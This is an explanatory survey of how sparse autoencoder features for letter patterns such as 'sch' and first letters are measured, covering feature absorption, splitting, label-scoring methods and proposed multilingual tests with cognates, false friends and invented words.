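The researchers measured false alarms and misses together by calculating the correlation between the feature's activation and the score, after setting negative scores to zero. The correlation was 0.74 over 40 million tokens, where 1 would be a perfect match. A feature for DNA sequences reached 0.8 on a similar test, and some of the mismatch arose because the test missed real sequences that contained spaces or punctuation. Setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, so the model uses the feature.

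This is good evidence that a feature can work across several languages that share a script, at least in a tiny model. But a feature that fires on nearly every character of a script doesn't distinguish one letter from another, so it isn't a letter feature. The method would still suit letters well, because a computer can check exactly whether a word contains "sch". Researchers could draw the same histogram for German, English and Italian text without estimating any probabilities.

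### Scoring specificity at each strength

Most features have no such simple test. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on how well the text matched the proposed description, then plotted the ratings against activation strength.

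They report that, for four features chosen because their descriptions were simple, text that strongly activated a feature matched its description well, and the match worsened as activation weakened. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired most strongly on mentions of the bridge and more weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

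Ratings like these measure specificity, which is close to precision. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, or recall, because that requires an unbiased sample of text that fits the description. As a basic check, they tested the Golden Gate feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It had the highest average activation of any feature in every example, which is how a feature for meaning rather than letters should behave.

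The paper also includes a feature that could initially be mistaken for a spelling feature. It fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python code, and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages. But it did not fire on typos in English prose, and it did fire on code that divided by zero. The researchers concluded that it represents errors in code, which examples of misspelled variables alone would not have shown.

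More recent work compares whole distributions of activations. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues propose a separability score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they do not overlap. For a supposed "sch" feature, one could compare its activations on words that contain "sch" with those on words that contain only "sc" or "ch". A large distance would mean the feature separates full matches from partial ones, even if it fires on both.

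### How a partial match can activate a feature

A feature's score is a dot product plus a bias, so if the encoder direction is a sum of several letter directions, a word with only some of those letters gets part of the full score.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the model has a direction for each letter in each position of a word, all of them of length 1 and at right angles to one another. A feature for "begins with sch" could then have the encoder direction

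w = 1.6 (s in first place) + 1.7 (c in second place) + 1.7 (h in third place)

and a bias of −1.0. If each letter that is present has strength 1, "Schule" scores 1.6 + 1.7 + 1.7 − 1.0 = 4.0. Italian "scena" ("scene") has only the s and the c in the right places, so it scores 1.6 + 1.7 − 1.0 = 2.3. The table gives the scores for several words, ignoring capitals, and whether the feature fires at three different thresholds.

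| Word | Letters in the right place | Score | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schule | s, c, h | 4.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| school | s, c, h | 4.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| acht (German, "eight") | c, h | 2.4 | yes | yes | no |
| scena | s, c | 2.3 | yes | yes | no |
| such | s | 0.6 | yes | no | no |
| Tisch | none | −1.0 | no | no | no |
| table | none | −1.0 | no | no | no |

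With a threshold of 3, the feature looks like an exact detector for words that begin with "sch". With a threshold of 1, it needs at least two of the three letters, and with a threshold of 0, one letter is enough. The model and the encoder direction are the same in all three cases.

The threshold also greatly affects precision. Suppose a text has 100 words with all three letters in place, 900 with two and 4,000 with one. Precision for "begins with sch" is 100% at a threshold of 3, 10% at 1 and 2% at 0. Recall is 100% at all three thresholds. Because partial matches are much more common than full ones, they can make up most of a feature's firings even if each is weak.

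The type of SAE partly determines which of these patterns a dashboard displays. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains that the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use JumpReLU and that the SAEs it uses for Qwen and Llama use top-k. The Gemma-3 dashboards above use Gemma Scope 2, so they could omit a partial match even if it scored well above zero. The Gemma-2B and GPT-2 SAEs use ReLU, so they would keep such a match.

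A real model may not build the feature this way. For example, if "sch" is a single token, the encoder may rely on a direction for that token, and the s and c in "scena" would then not add to the feature's activation.

One documented case of a graded response to letters involves neurons, not SAE features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points, looking for neurons that fire on the same inputs in every model. Among these they found "alphabet neurons" for 18 of the 26 English letters. Each fires most strongly on the single-letter token and less strongly on tokens that begin with that letter.

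This fits the idea that single-letter tokens anchor a model's knowledge of spelling. Nobody has reported whether the same neurons fire on German or Spanish words that start with the same letter, and GPT-2 was trained mostly on English text.

To label neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token is all capitals or contains a digit. Each test measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation a label explains:

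1 − [(1 − β) × variance where the label is false + β × variance where it is true] / total variance

Here β is the share of tokens that fit the label. Unlike a list of top examples, this uses activations of every strength, but strong ones count for more.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a neuron's activation is 4 on 10 single-letter tokens "s", 1 on 40 longer tokens that begin with s, and 0 on 950 other tokens. The label "the single letter s" explains 80% of the variance, and "begins with s" explains 63%. The narrower label scores higher, although it leaves out 40 of the 50 tokens on which the neuron fires.

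### What weak firing might mean

Weak activation on "scena" or "such" has several possible explanations, and Templeton and colleagues raise most of them for features in general. These explanations imply different patterns, so a researcher could often tell them apart by looking at enough weak activations.

If activation strength reflects similarity in spelling, as in the worked example, it should rise with each matching letter, and by about the same amount in German, English and Italian. But it could also reflect other kinds of similarity, such as meaning. In a discussion of their paper, Chanin and colleagues mention a feature that is aligned with "assistance" and fires weakly on "help", which is related in meaning but spelled differently. They also mention a feature that came from a word of several tokens and fires on other words with the same prefix.

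Activation strength could instead reflect the model's confidence that the text spells "sch". If the tokeniser splits "sch" into "s" and "ch", the feature might fire weakly on "s", when "ch" is only one possible continuation, and strongly on "ch". The strength on "s" should then depend on how likely "ch" is to follow, and would probably be higher in a German sentence than in an English one.

Interference can change a feature's score for reasons unrelated to spelling. A model has more features than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles, and a strong feature can affect another's score. If an unrelated direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the "sch" encoder direction and is present at strength 20, it adds 2.0 to the score, more than any single letter does in the example. The affected words would seem random to someone looking for a pattern in their letters, and they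 would probably be different in another SAE or another model.

Bricken and colleagues found a match for their Arabic feature in a second model that differed only in its random starting point. The two features had a correlation of 0.91, but the second was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. Some of the weak firing in the first model was therefore probably an accident of training rather than part of what the feature represents.

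Partial absorption would make a feature fire weakly on text that fully matches its pattern. For instance, a "sch" feature might respond weakly to "school" if a feature for that word had taken over part of its role.

Finally, the label may be slightly wrong. A feature for German text would fire on many words with "sch" and many without it, so it would look like a noisy response to those letters.

Templeton and colleagues do not expect very weak activations to mean much. They found that rounding small activations to zero could improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse, and they point out that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring weak activations when steering or monitoring a model. But someone testing whether a feature responds to letters needs to look at weak activations, because most partial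 matches are likely to be there.

### Why top examples mislead

A feature's top examples leave out its weaker activations by design. They also depend on which text researchers search, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed in an older language model.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examines single neurons in BERT's last layer by finding the ten sentences that activated each one most in each of four English datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meanings of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Each list suggests a different label for the neuron, and anyone who had seen only one list would have been confident in its label.

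Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Two annotators looked at lists of sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the random sets of sentences. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

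The researchers suggest three causes. The first is that each dataset covers only a small part of the language. A simple classifier could tell which of the four datasets a sentence came from using only BERT's vectors. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The third is annotator error.

These were neurons in a model without SAEs, and each activation stood for a whole sentence, so the figures may not apply to SAE features. The problem of narrow text does apply, and it is especially serious for questions about several languages. If Arabic script has the same 0.13% share in the Gemma-2-27B dashboards' text as it had in the data of Bricken and colleagues, those 3.1 million tokens include only about 4,000 in Arabic script. A feature that fired equally on "sch" in every language would have a top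 list full of "school", "schedule" and "scheme" because English is so much more common, and a labelling model might well call it a feature for schools and planning.

A label can also fit a feature's known examples even when the feature misses other text that matches the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on newly generated text that was supposed to activate them. Eight of the features had labels that scored above 0.9 for explaining known examples, but none of the eight fired on the new text. Three of them possibly failed because the relevant words came at the very start of the generated passages. A label might also hold in one language or script and fail in another, which Karne (2026) examines using Serbian text in Latin and Cyrillic.

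## Checking features against known first letters

A feature's top examples do not show which words it misses. For spelling, though, a short program can list every token that begins with S, so the misses are easy to count. Chanin and colleagues did this and found that features that seem to represent first letters do not activate on many words that begin with those letters. They traced part of the problem to feature absorption, which occurred in every SAE they tested.

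### The first-letter task

The prompt gives the first letter of a few words, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", and then leaves the letter blank for a new word, such as "dog". Every test word is a single token made only of English letters, with or without a space in front. The researchers read the model's activations at the token for "dog".

The experiments mostly used Google's Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs released with it, in two widths (dictionary sizes) of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The SAEs also vary in sparsity, which researchers report as L0, the average number of features active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Gemma-2-2B is good at naming the first letters of tokens of any length, so few of the misses are due to the model being unable to identify the letter.

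For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They then chose the SAE feature whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.) For most letters, one or two features clearly stood out. They also tried k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier limited to k features. With k = 1, this gave nearly identical results.

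None of the SAEs matched the probe. The letter features had high precision and low recall in sparse SAEs, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. The average F1 score was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But rare letters such as z did best at the lowest L0, while others peaked at around 30 to 50. Polish uses z far more than English does, so an L0 that suits English text may not suit Polish, though nobody seems to have checked.

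### Feature splitting

Some of the low recall is harmless, because a letter can have more than one feature. In an SAE from the model's first layer, one feature fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case l and another on tokens that begin with a capital L. This is feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues detected splits by raising k one step at a time. If an extra feature improved the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For L, the second feature added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01. For N, no extra feature made much difference.

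Two of the printed examples for the lower-case l feature are not English. The feature fires on the token "la" inside "naplaćuje" (Croatian or Serbian for "charges a fee") and on "li" in what looks like a surname, "Søli". So it responds to the first letter of a token, even when the token doesn't start the word, and it works in at least some non-English text. But both tokens also occur in English, so these examples can't show that the feature would fire on tokens found only in Croatian.

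### The missing S in "short"

In an SAE from layer 3, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 has an F1 score of 0.81 and looks like a good detector for "starts with S". But it does not fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word, fires instead.

To find out which feature the model was relying on, the researchers set each one to zero in turn, a step called ablation. They measured the effect on

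m = (score for the correct letter) − (average score for the other 25 letters)

where each score is a logit, the raw number a model gives to a possible next token. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the missing feature could change the output. Ablating the "short" feature lowered m by more than 6. The effect of every other feature was well below 0.5.

The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the S feature, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers removed this S component from the "short" feature and repeated the ablation, the feature no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been using the S component.

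### Why absorption lowers the training loss

Training penalises an SAE for feature activity. If the SAE has one feature for the word "short" and another for words beginning with S, both have to fire on "short". Since "short" always begins with S, having the "short" feature also represent the first letter lowers the penalty.

In the simplest case, let S be the direction for "starts with S" and w be the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. The model's activation vector is S + w on "short" and S on every other word that starts with the letter S.

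| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction of the S feature | S | S − w |
| Encoder direction of the "short" feature | w | w |
| Decoder direction of the S feature | S | S |
| Decoder direction of the "short" feature | w | w + S |
| S feature's activation on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "short" feature's activation on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Total activity on "short" | 2 | 1 |

With absorption, the S feature's score on "short" is (S − w) · (S + w) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it does not activate. Its score on any other S word is still 1. This is possible because the SAE's encoder and decoder are separate, so the feature can detect every S word except "short" while its decoder direction remains plain S. Both solutions reconstruct every vector perfectly.

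Suppose a text has 100 words that begin with S, five of them "short". If the S feature and the "short" feature both fire on "short", total activity is 95 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 105. With absorption, only the "short" feature fires on those five words, and the total is 100. Chanin and colleagues prove the general case, where a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The S feature fires at 1 − δ on "short", so total activity there is 2 − δ, while reconstruction remains perfect. The loss therefore falls as δ rises, until absorption is complete at δ = 1.

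The proof lets the "short" feature's decoder direction become longer than 1. Standard SAEs fix that length, according to Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. With the length fixed at 1, the feature has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to write both directions, and the total for the text is about 102. Absorption still lowers the total, but by less than in the proof.

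Absorption helps top-k SAEs too, although they have no penalty on activity. If "short" needs one active feature instead of two, the SAE can activate another feature to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found the same absorption pattern when they trained a top-k SAE on artificial data.

Their artificial data also show that these gaps come from how the features are related. They built vectors from four known directions and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with S, the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. The general direction was still in the data, so the gap came from the SAE. Likewise, the S feature's failure to fire on "short" does not mean that Gemma lacks the information that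 "short" begins with S.

### Partial absorption

In real models, the strength of the S direction probably varies between words or contexts. The "short" feature always writes S and w in the same ratio, so it can't adjust for this variation, and the S feature may fire weakly to supply the missing S. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, and they reproduced it by varying the strength of the general direction in their artificial data. The results below use "S" and "short" in place of their unnamed directions.

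| Strength of S in the data | Strength of "short" in the data | S feature fires at | "short" feature fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The words in the first two rows both begin with S, but the S feature fires less than a quarter as strongly on the second. A researcher who used activation strength to measure how well the letters match would wrongly conclude that "short" is only a partial match. Weak firing on a full match is a reason to look for a second feature that is active on the same word.

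The general feature can fire too weakly even when the specific direction sometimes occurs without the general one. In another simulation, the specific direction occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00.

### Measuring absorption

To count cases like "short", Chanin and colleagues first found all the features that a letter had split into. They then collected the tokens on which all of those features were inactive but the probe detected the letter, and estimated the effect of ablating each of the other features. A token counted as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 greater than the next largest. The absorption rate is the number of these tokens divided by the number on which the probe correctly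 detected the letter.

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern by layer. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

These rates are probably too low, because the method doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several features share the missing letter. It also stops working at around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it will write its answer, so ablating features at the word has little effect.

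Karvonen and colleagues (one of whom is Chanin) therefore changed the measure. Their version has no ablation step. For each token, it adds up how much of the probe's direction comes from the letter features, and how much from other features:

absorption score = other features / (other features + letter features)

If the S features contribute 3 units along the S direction and other features contribute 6, the score for that token is 6/9, or 0.67. The score is zero if the S features account for all of the S direction in the model's activation. The SAE's overall score is the average over every token the probe classifies correctly.

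This version detects partial absorption and works at every layer. But with the published settings, any other feature that points even slightly in the probe's direction counts as absorbing the letter, so some of the score may come from chance overlap between directions.

Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse in every type of SAE as they increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though only slightly in one type. A higher L0 reduced absorption. Someone who wants a complete list of the words a letter feature covers may therefore do better with a small SAE, even though larger ones reconstruct the model's activations more accurately.

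### Attempts to prevent it

The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 features arranged in five nested dictionaries. The smallest contains the first 2,048 features, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector using only its own features. If the S feature is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" feature is not, the S feature has to activate on "short" to avoid leaving an error in that dictionary's reconstruction.

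At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, which applies the top-k limit across a whole batch of tokens. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one feature per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the model's activations (70% instead of 72%), and its five dictionaries made training take about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's tests, so these scores are not comparable with the original absorption rates. The score of 0.49 also isn't the share of words missed, because SAEBench's published version of the score also counts a letter feature that fires weakly as partly absorbed.

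The nested design does not obviously prevent absorption when both features are in the smallest dictionary. Features for very common words are probably there, because the smallest dictionary has to cover as much text as it can with few features. Absorption by features for words such as "she" may therefore be the hardest kind to remove, although the low average score suggests that it is not a large problem overall.

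Bussmann and colleagues also saw absorption in features unrelated to spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

Later designs trade off accuracy and absorption in different ways. *C²R* (2026) adds a consistency term to the training loss. It reports the least absorption of any method that reconstructs activations accurately, but it doesn't count Matryoshka SAEs among those methods. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) carries over a core of features from earlier Matryoshka SAEs. It matched or improved on their absorption scores, but automatic labels fitted its features much less well in the sparsest versions. *Tree SAE* (2026)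 and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also test new designs on first letters, and the latter extends the test to families of concepts.

Small differences between such scores may not mean much. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether 34 scores could distinguish four similar Matryoshka designs, and only 7 showed a difference clearly larger than chance. That audit left out the absorption score, which is meant to diagnose one fault rather than measure general quality. A gap as wide as that between 0.05 and 0.49 is unlikely to be noise, but a gap of 0.02 could be.

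### Related words and translations

The feature for "short" covers forms of a single word, but absorbing features may be broader. For example, the "assistance" feature also fires weakly on "help". Joseph Bloom, one of the researchers, said in the online discussion of the absorption paper that this feature had absorbed both "a" and "h". A feature has only one decoder direction, so this one presumably adds a little of both letters whenever it fires, including an unwanted "a" on "help".

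Another participant asked whether a "snake" feature could absorb the first letter of the French word for snake. Bloom thought this was possible, and more likely if the French word also began with S (as "serpent" does). He added that the team had sometimes seen absorption on rare tokens, such as a translation of a common word. These informal remarks came without counts or specific examples, so they suggest what to look for but don't show how often it happens.

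If they are right, a feature for a meaning could hide a letter feature in several languages. English "snake", French "serpent" and German "Schlange" all begin with S, so an SAE with one feature for all three would reduce its activity by absorbing the S. "Dog", "chien" and "Hund" begin with different letters, but if most of the SAE's training text is in English, a shared "dog" feature might still absorb some of the D, as in the simulation with a 95% link, and then wrongly add a trace of D to "Hund".

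### When a letter feature is silent on a foreign word

Nobody appears to have measured absorption separately for different languages, so its consequences for cross-language claims can only be inferred. The main one is that a letter feature is not necessarily limited to English just because it fails to fire on a foreign word. If the S feature fires on "snow" but not on the German word "Schlange", a probe trained on German words and a look at the other active features would help to explain why.

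| Finding on "Schlange" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe does not find the S | The model may not represent the letter clearly there |
| The probe finds the S, and a feature for the word or its meaning carries it | Absorption |
| The probe finds the S, and another feature fires on German words that begin with S | The letter feature has split by language |
| The probe finds the S, but no feature carries it | The SAE has not captured the letter in this word |

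Only the third result would show that the SAE has separate letter features for English and German. Even then, the model could be using one direction for both languages, which the SAE has split into two features. K-sparse probing on a mixture of English and German words would detect such a split, because adding a second feature to the probe would raise the F1 score.

Absorption could also make a letter feature look less English than it is. In the worked example, absorption saves one unit each time the word occurs, so it saves the most on frequent words, which are also the most likely to have their own features. In an SAE trained mainly on English text, most of those words will be English. A letter feature might then miss "she" and "school" but fire on rarer German words, and someone reading its examples could mistake it for a feature for foreign text. Bloom expected frequency to have a strong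 effect but said this needed further investigation. Until the effect is measured, a fair comparison between two languages should use words that are about equally common in the SAE's training text.

The first-letter task also seems to have no published version for a language other than English. The English version may already include some foreign words, because it accepts any token made up only of English letters. "Schlange" would qualify if it were a single token, while "über" and "школа" would not. Sorting the existing results by language would therefore be an easy first step for languages in Latin script. Cyrillic would need new probes and a new prompt.

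## Testing a feature with edited and invented words

A program can check a label like "starts with S", but most labels are vaguer, so researchers usually ask another language model whether the label fits the text. A label can pass this check and still be wrong about the letters. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers need to choose, alter or invent words that separate the letters from the sound, meaning and tokens that normally come with them.

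### Scoring a label with another model

In the oldest method, simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Simulation is expensive, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper scores, including two that need only yes-or-no answers:

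- In detection, the scoring model reads the label and a set of passages, and picks out the passages that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, each passage has marks around some of its tokens, and the scoring model decides whether the marks are in the right place.

Given the label "words containing sch" and the passage "The school closed early", a detection scorer should pick the passage. A fuzzing scorer should accept the passage when "school" is marked and reject it when "early" is marked.

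Detection doesn't test which word the feature fires on, so the label "sch" could pass even if the feature fired on the word after "school". Fuzzing does test this, but it can miss the context. If a feature fires on "sch" only in German text, the label "sch" still matches the right tokens and gets a high fuzzing score. Detection would reveal the mistake only if the non-activating passages included English words such as "school", and those passages are often a random sample. If one English passage in 200 contains "sch", a random sample of 100 will more often than not contain none.

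Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They recommend using more than one score, because each fails in a different way.

They also scored labels on passages from ten bands of activation strength. Labels based only on a feature's top examples were better at rejecting text that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the text that did, especially in the weakest bands. Labels based on examples from all the bands missed less, though some were too broad to be useful. If a "sch" feature fires weakly on "scena", a label written from its top examples will probably not mention "sc", and a score based on top examples won't reveal the gap.

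Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to pipeline choices.

### Checking the strings a label covers

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a label as a claim that a neuron fires on every string that fits the label and on no others. The paper tests 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, using labels that GPT-4 had written for an earlier project, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

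For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron did fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the label. The average recall was 0.64 and the average precision 0.50. (Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round because they judge the label's predictions rather than the neuron's firings.) A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

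The F1 scores were almost uncorrelated with the simulation scores (−0.1). Huang and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", and the random ones are very unlikely to contain "2001", so the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. A feature that fires only on "school" could likewise get a perfect score with the label "words containing sch".

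The researchers checked GPT-3.5's output by hand and found over 95% of the sentences were valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about form, such as spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't receive text as individual letters. For those labels, the researchers used a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches character by character.

Testing a feature with edited or invented words works only if its label makes clear which strings it covers. One neuron's label was "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", which could mean every word that begins with those two letters or negative prefixes in general, including "un-" and "in-". More than 30% of the labels in the set contained the phrase "related to".

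### Writing the label as a pattern

One solution is to replace the sentence with a pattern. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues fitted n-grams with wildcards to text that activates a feature, then used the patterns to find test passages, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. An n-gram is a run of n items, usually words or tokens, and a wildcard matches any item. If a feature fires on "school" in "the old school" and "the new school", the pattern might be "the * school".

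A program can find every match for such a pattern, so nobody has to interpret it. But a pattern made of whole tokens can express "contains sch" only by listing every token with those letters. If the list is built only from English examples, it will leave out the German tokens, and a test based on it will not show whether the feature fires on them.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a notation that covers meaning as well as form. Its basic elements are symbols, which match an exact string; lexemes, which match the forms of a word ("color", "colors", "coloring"); and fields, which match words related in meaning ("red", "blue"). A label can combine these elements and restrict them to a context, such as politics.

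This notation makes the labelling model choose between several of the rival explanations for a "sch" feature. It uses a symbol for letters, a lexeme for a word and a field for meaning, and a context could specify German text. However, it has no element for sound or for the start of a word.

The structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones on standard scores, and they were more consistent. Labelling the same feature several times, using different samples of its activating text, produced identical structured labels 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that write ordinary sentences. The notation doesn't specify whether a symbol for "fruit" also matches "Fruit", which is a weakness for German, where all nouns begin with a capital. An ordinary regular expression is clearer for spelling. For example, the pattern `\bsch`, with case ignored, matches "sch" only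 at the start of a word.

Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to read a feature's label and write three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. They measured the gap between the feature's highest activation on the three phrases and its activation on the near miss. Participants did at least as well with structured labels for 9 of the 12 features. Near misses are even more useful for testing spelling features, since changing one letter of a word produces a near miss.

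### Testing a feature without a label

When a feature fails any of these tests, either the feature or its label could be at fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests features without using labels. For each feature, the researchers searched 2 million tokens of text for passages that activated it. They kept the ten with the strongest activations and five more chosen at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. They cut each passage to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten texts similar to these passages. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

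The researchers also tried giving GPT-4.1-mini an automatic label along with the passages. This made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main results come from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and removed those that were too rare or that often stopped firing when the passages were cut short, which left 2,061. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the label score (0.24), so the label score is a poor guide to how much a feature misses.

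GPT-4.1-mini might simply have written unsuitable texts, so the researchers ran a blind check on 102 samples, all for features with high label scores. Annotators compared each sample with passages that activated the feature:

| Sample | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one "unrelated" |
| Another passage that did activate it | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
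| New text written for a different feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The failed texts were therefore almost as close a match as real activating passages. GPT-4.1-mini did not copy long stretches of the examples. A new text shared a run of five or more tokens with an activating passage 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two activating passages.

Wider SAEs had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The same trend appeared in all seven SAE designs compared, including Matryoshka SAEs. That design greatly reduces absorption, so absorption is probably not the whole explanation. SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. Excluding rare and context-dependent features makes the comparison between widths less even, because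 it removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one.

This method would be a weak test of whether a spelling feature works in several languages. If the passages are mostly English, GPT-4.1-mini will probably write more English text. A feature could fire on all of it and get a perfect score without anyone testing "Schule" or "scherzo". Asking for other words with the same letters would fix this, but it would also reintroduce the label. The score also ignores activation strength, so a weak response counts as much as a strong one.

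### A test for "sch" in several languages

The test below combines methods from several published studies. It takes the idea of testing both strings that fit and strings that don't from Huang and colleagues, and the use of near misses from Boggust and colleagues. Kallini and colleagues used false friends (words with the same spelling but different meanings) to study the effects of a shared vocabulary, and Tanwar and colleagues used them to compare spelling with meaning. Neither group tested individual features. *SubTokenTest* used misspellings and random letters, but with probes.

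"Historisch" means "historical" in both German and Dutch, but it ends with the sound "sh" in German and "s" in Dutch. When it follows a space, it also has the same tokens in either language. A letter feature should therefore fire about equally in both languages.

**Same sound, different letters.** German "Schuh" and English "shoe" sound almost alike and mean the same thing, but only the German word contains "sch".

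Cognates, words with a common origin, often share letters, sound and meaning, so the most useful ones are those that now differ in at least one of these. Spanish "escuela" comes from the same Latin word as "school" and has the same meaning, but it doesn't contain "sch".

False friends can help test whether a feature depends on meaning or language. In English, a "schmuck" is a fool, while the German adjective "schmuck" means "neat" or "smart". The word has the same letters, the same tokens and nearly the same sound in "My boss is a schmuck" and "Das Haus ist schmuck". If a feature fires equally on the word in both sentences, it is unlikely to depend on the meaning or on German text, though it could still be responding to a token rather than the spelling.

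German and Dutch share the suffix "-isch", which forms adjectives such as "historisch". The German word "Tisch" ends in the same four letters, but they are part of its stem. A feature for the suffix should fire on "historisch" and not on "Tisch".

**Nonce words.** A nonce word is one invented for a test, such as "schovand". It has no meaning for the feature to track, and a researcher can put it into an English, German or Italian sentence. Its pronunciation is uncertain, because an English speaker might begin it with either "sk" or "sh".

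Changing one letter of "schovand" can break up the "sch" (as in "scrovand") or leave it intact (as in "schoband"). Any edit can make a word less familiar or change its tokens, so comparing the two edited words is safer than comparing either with the original.

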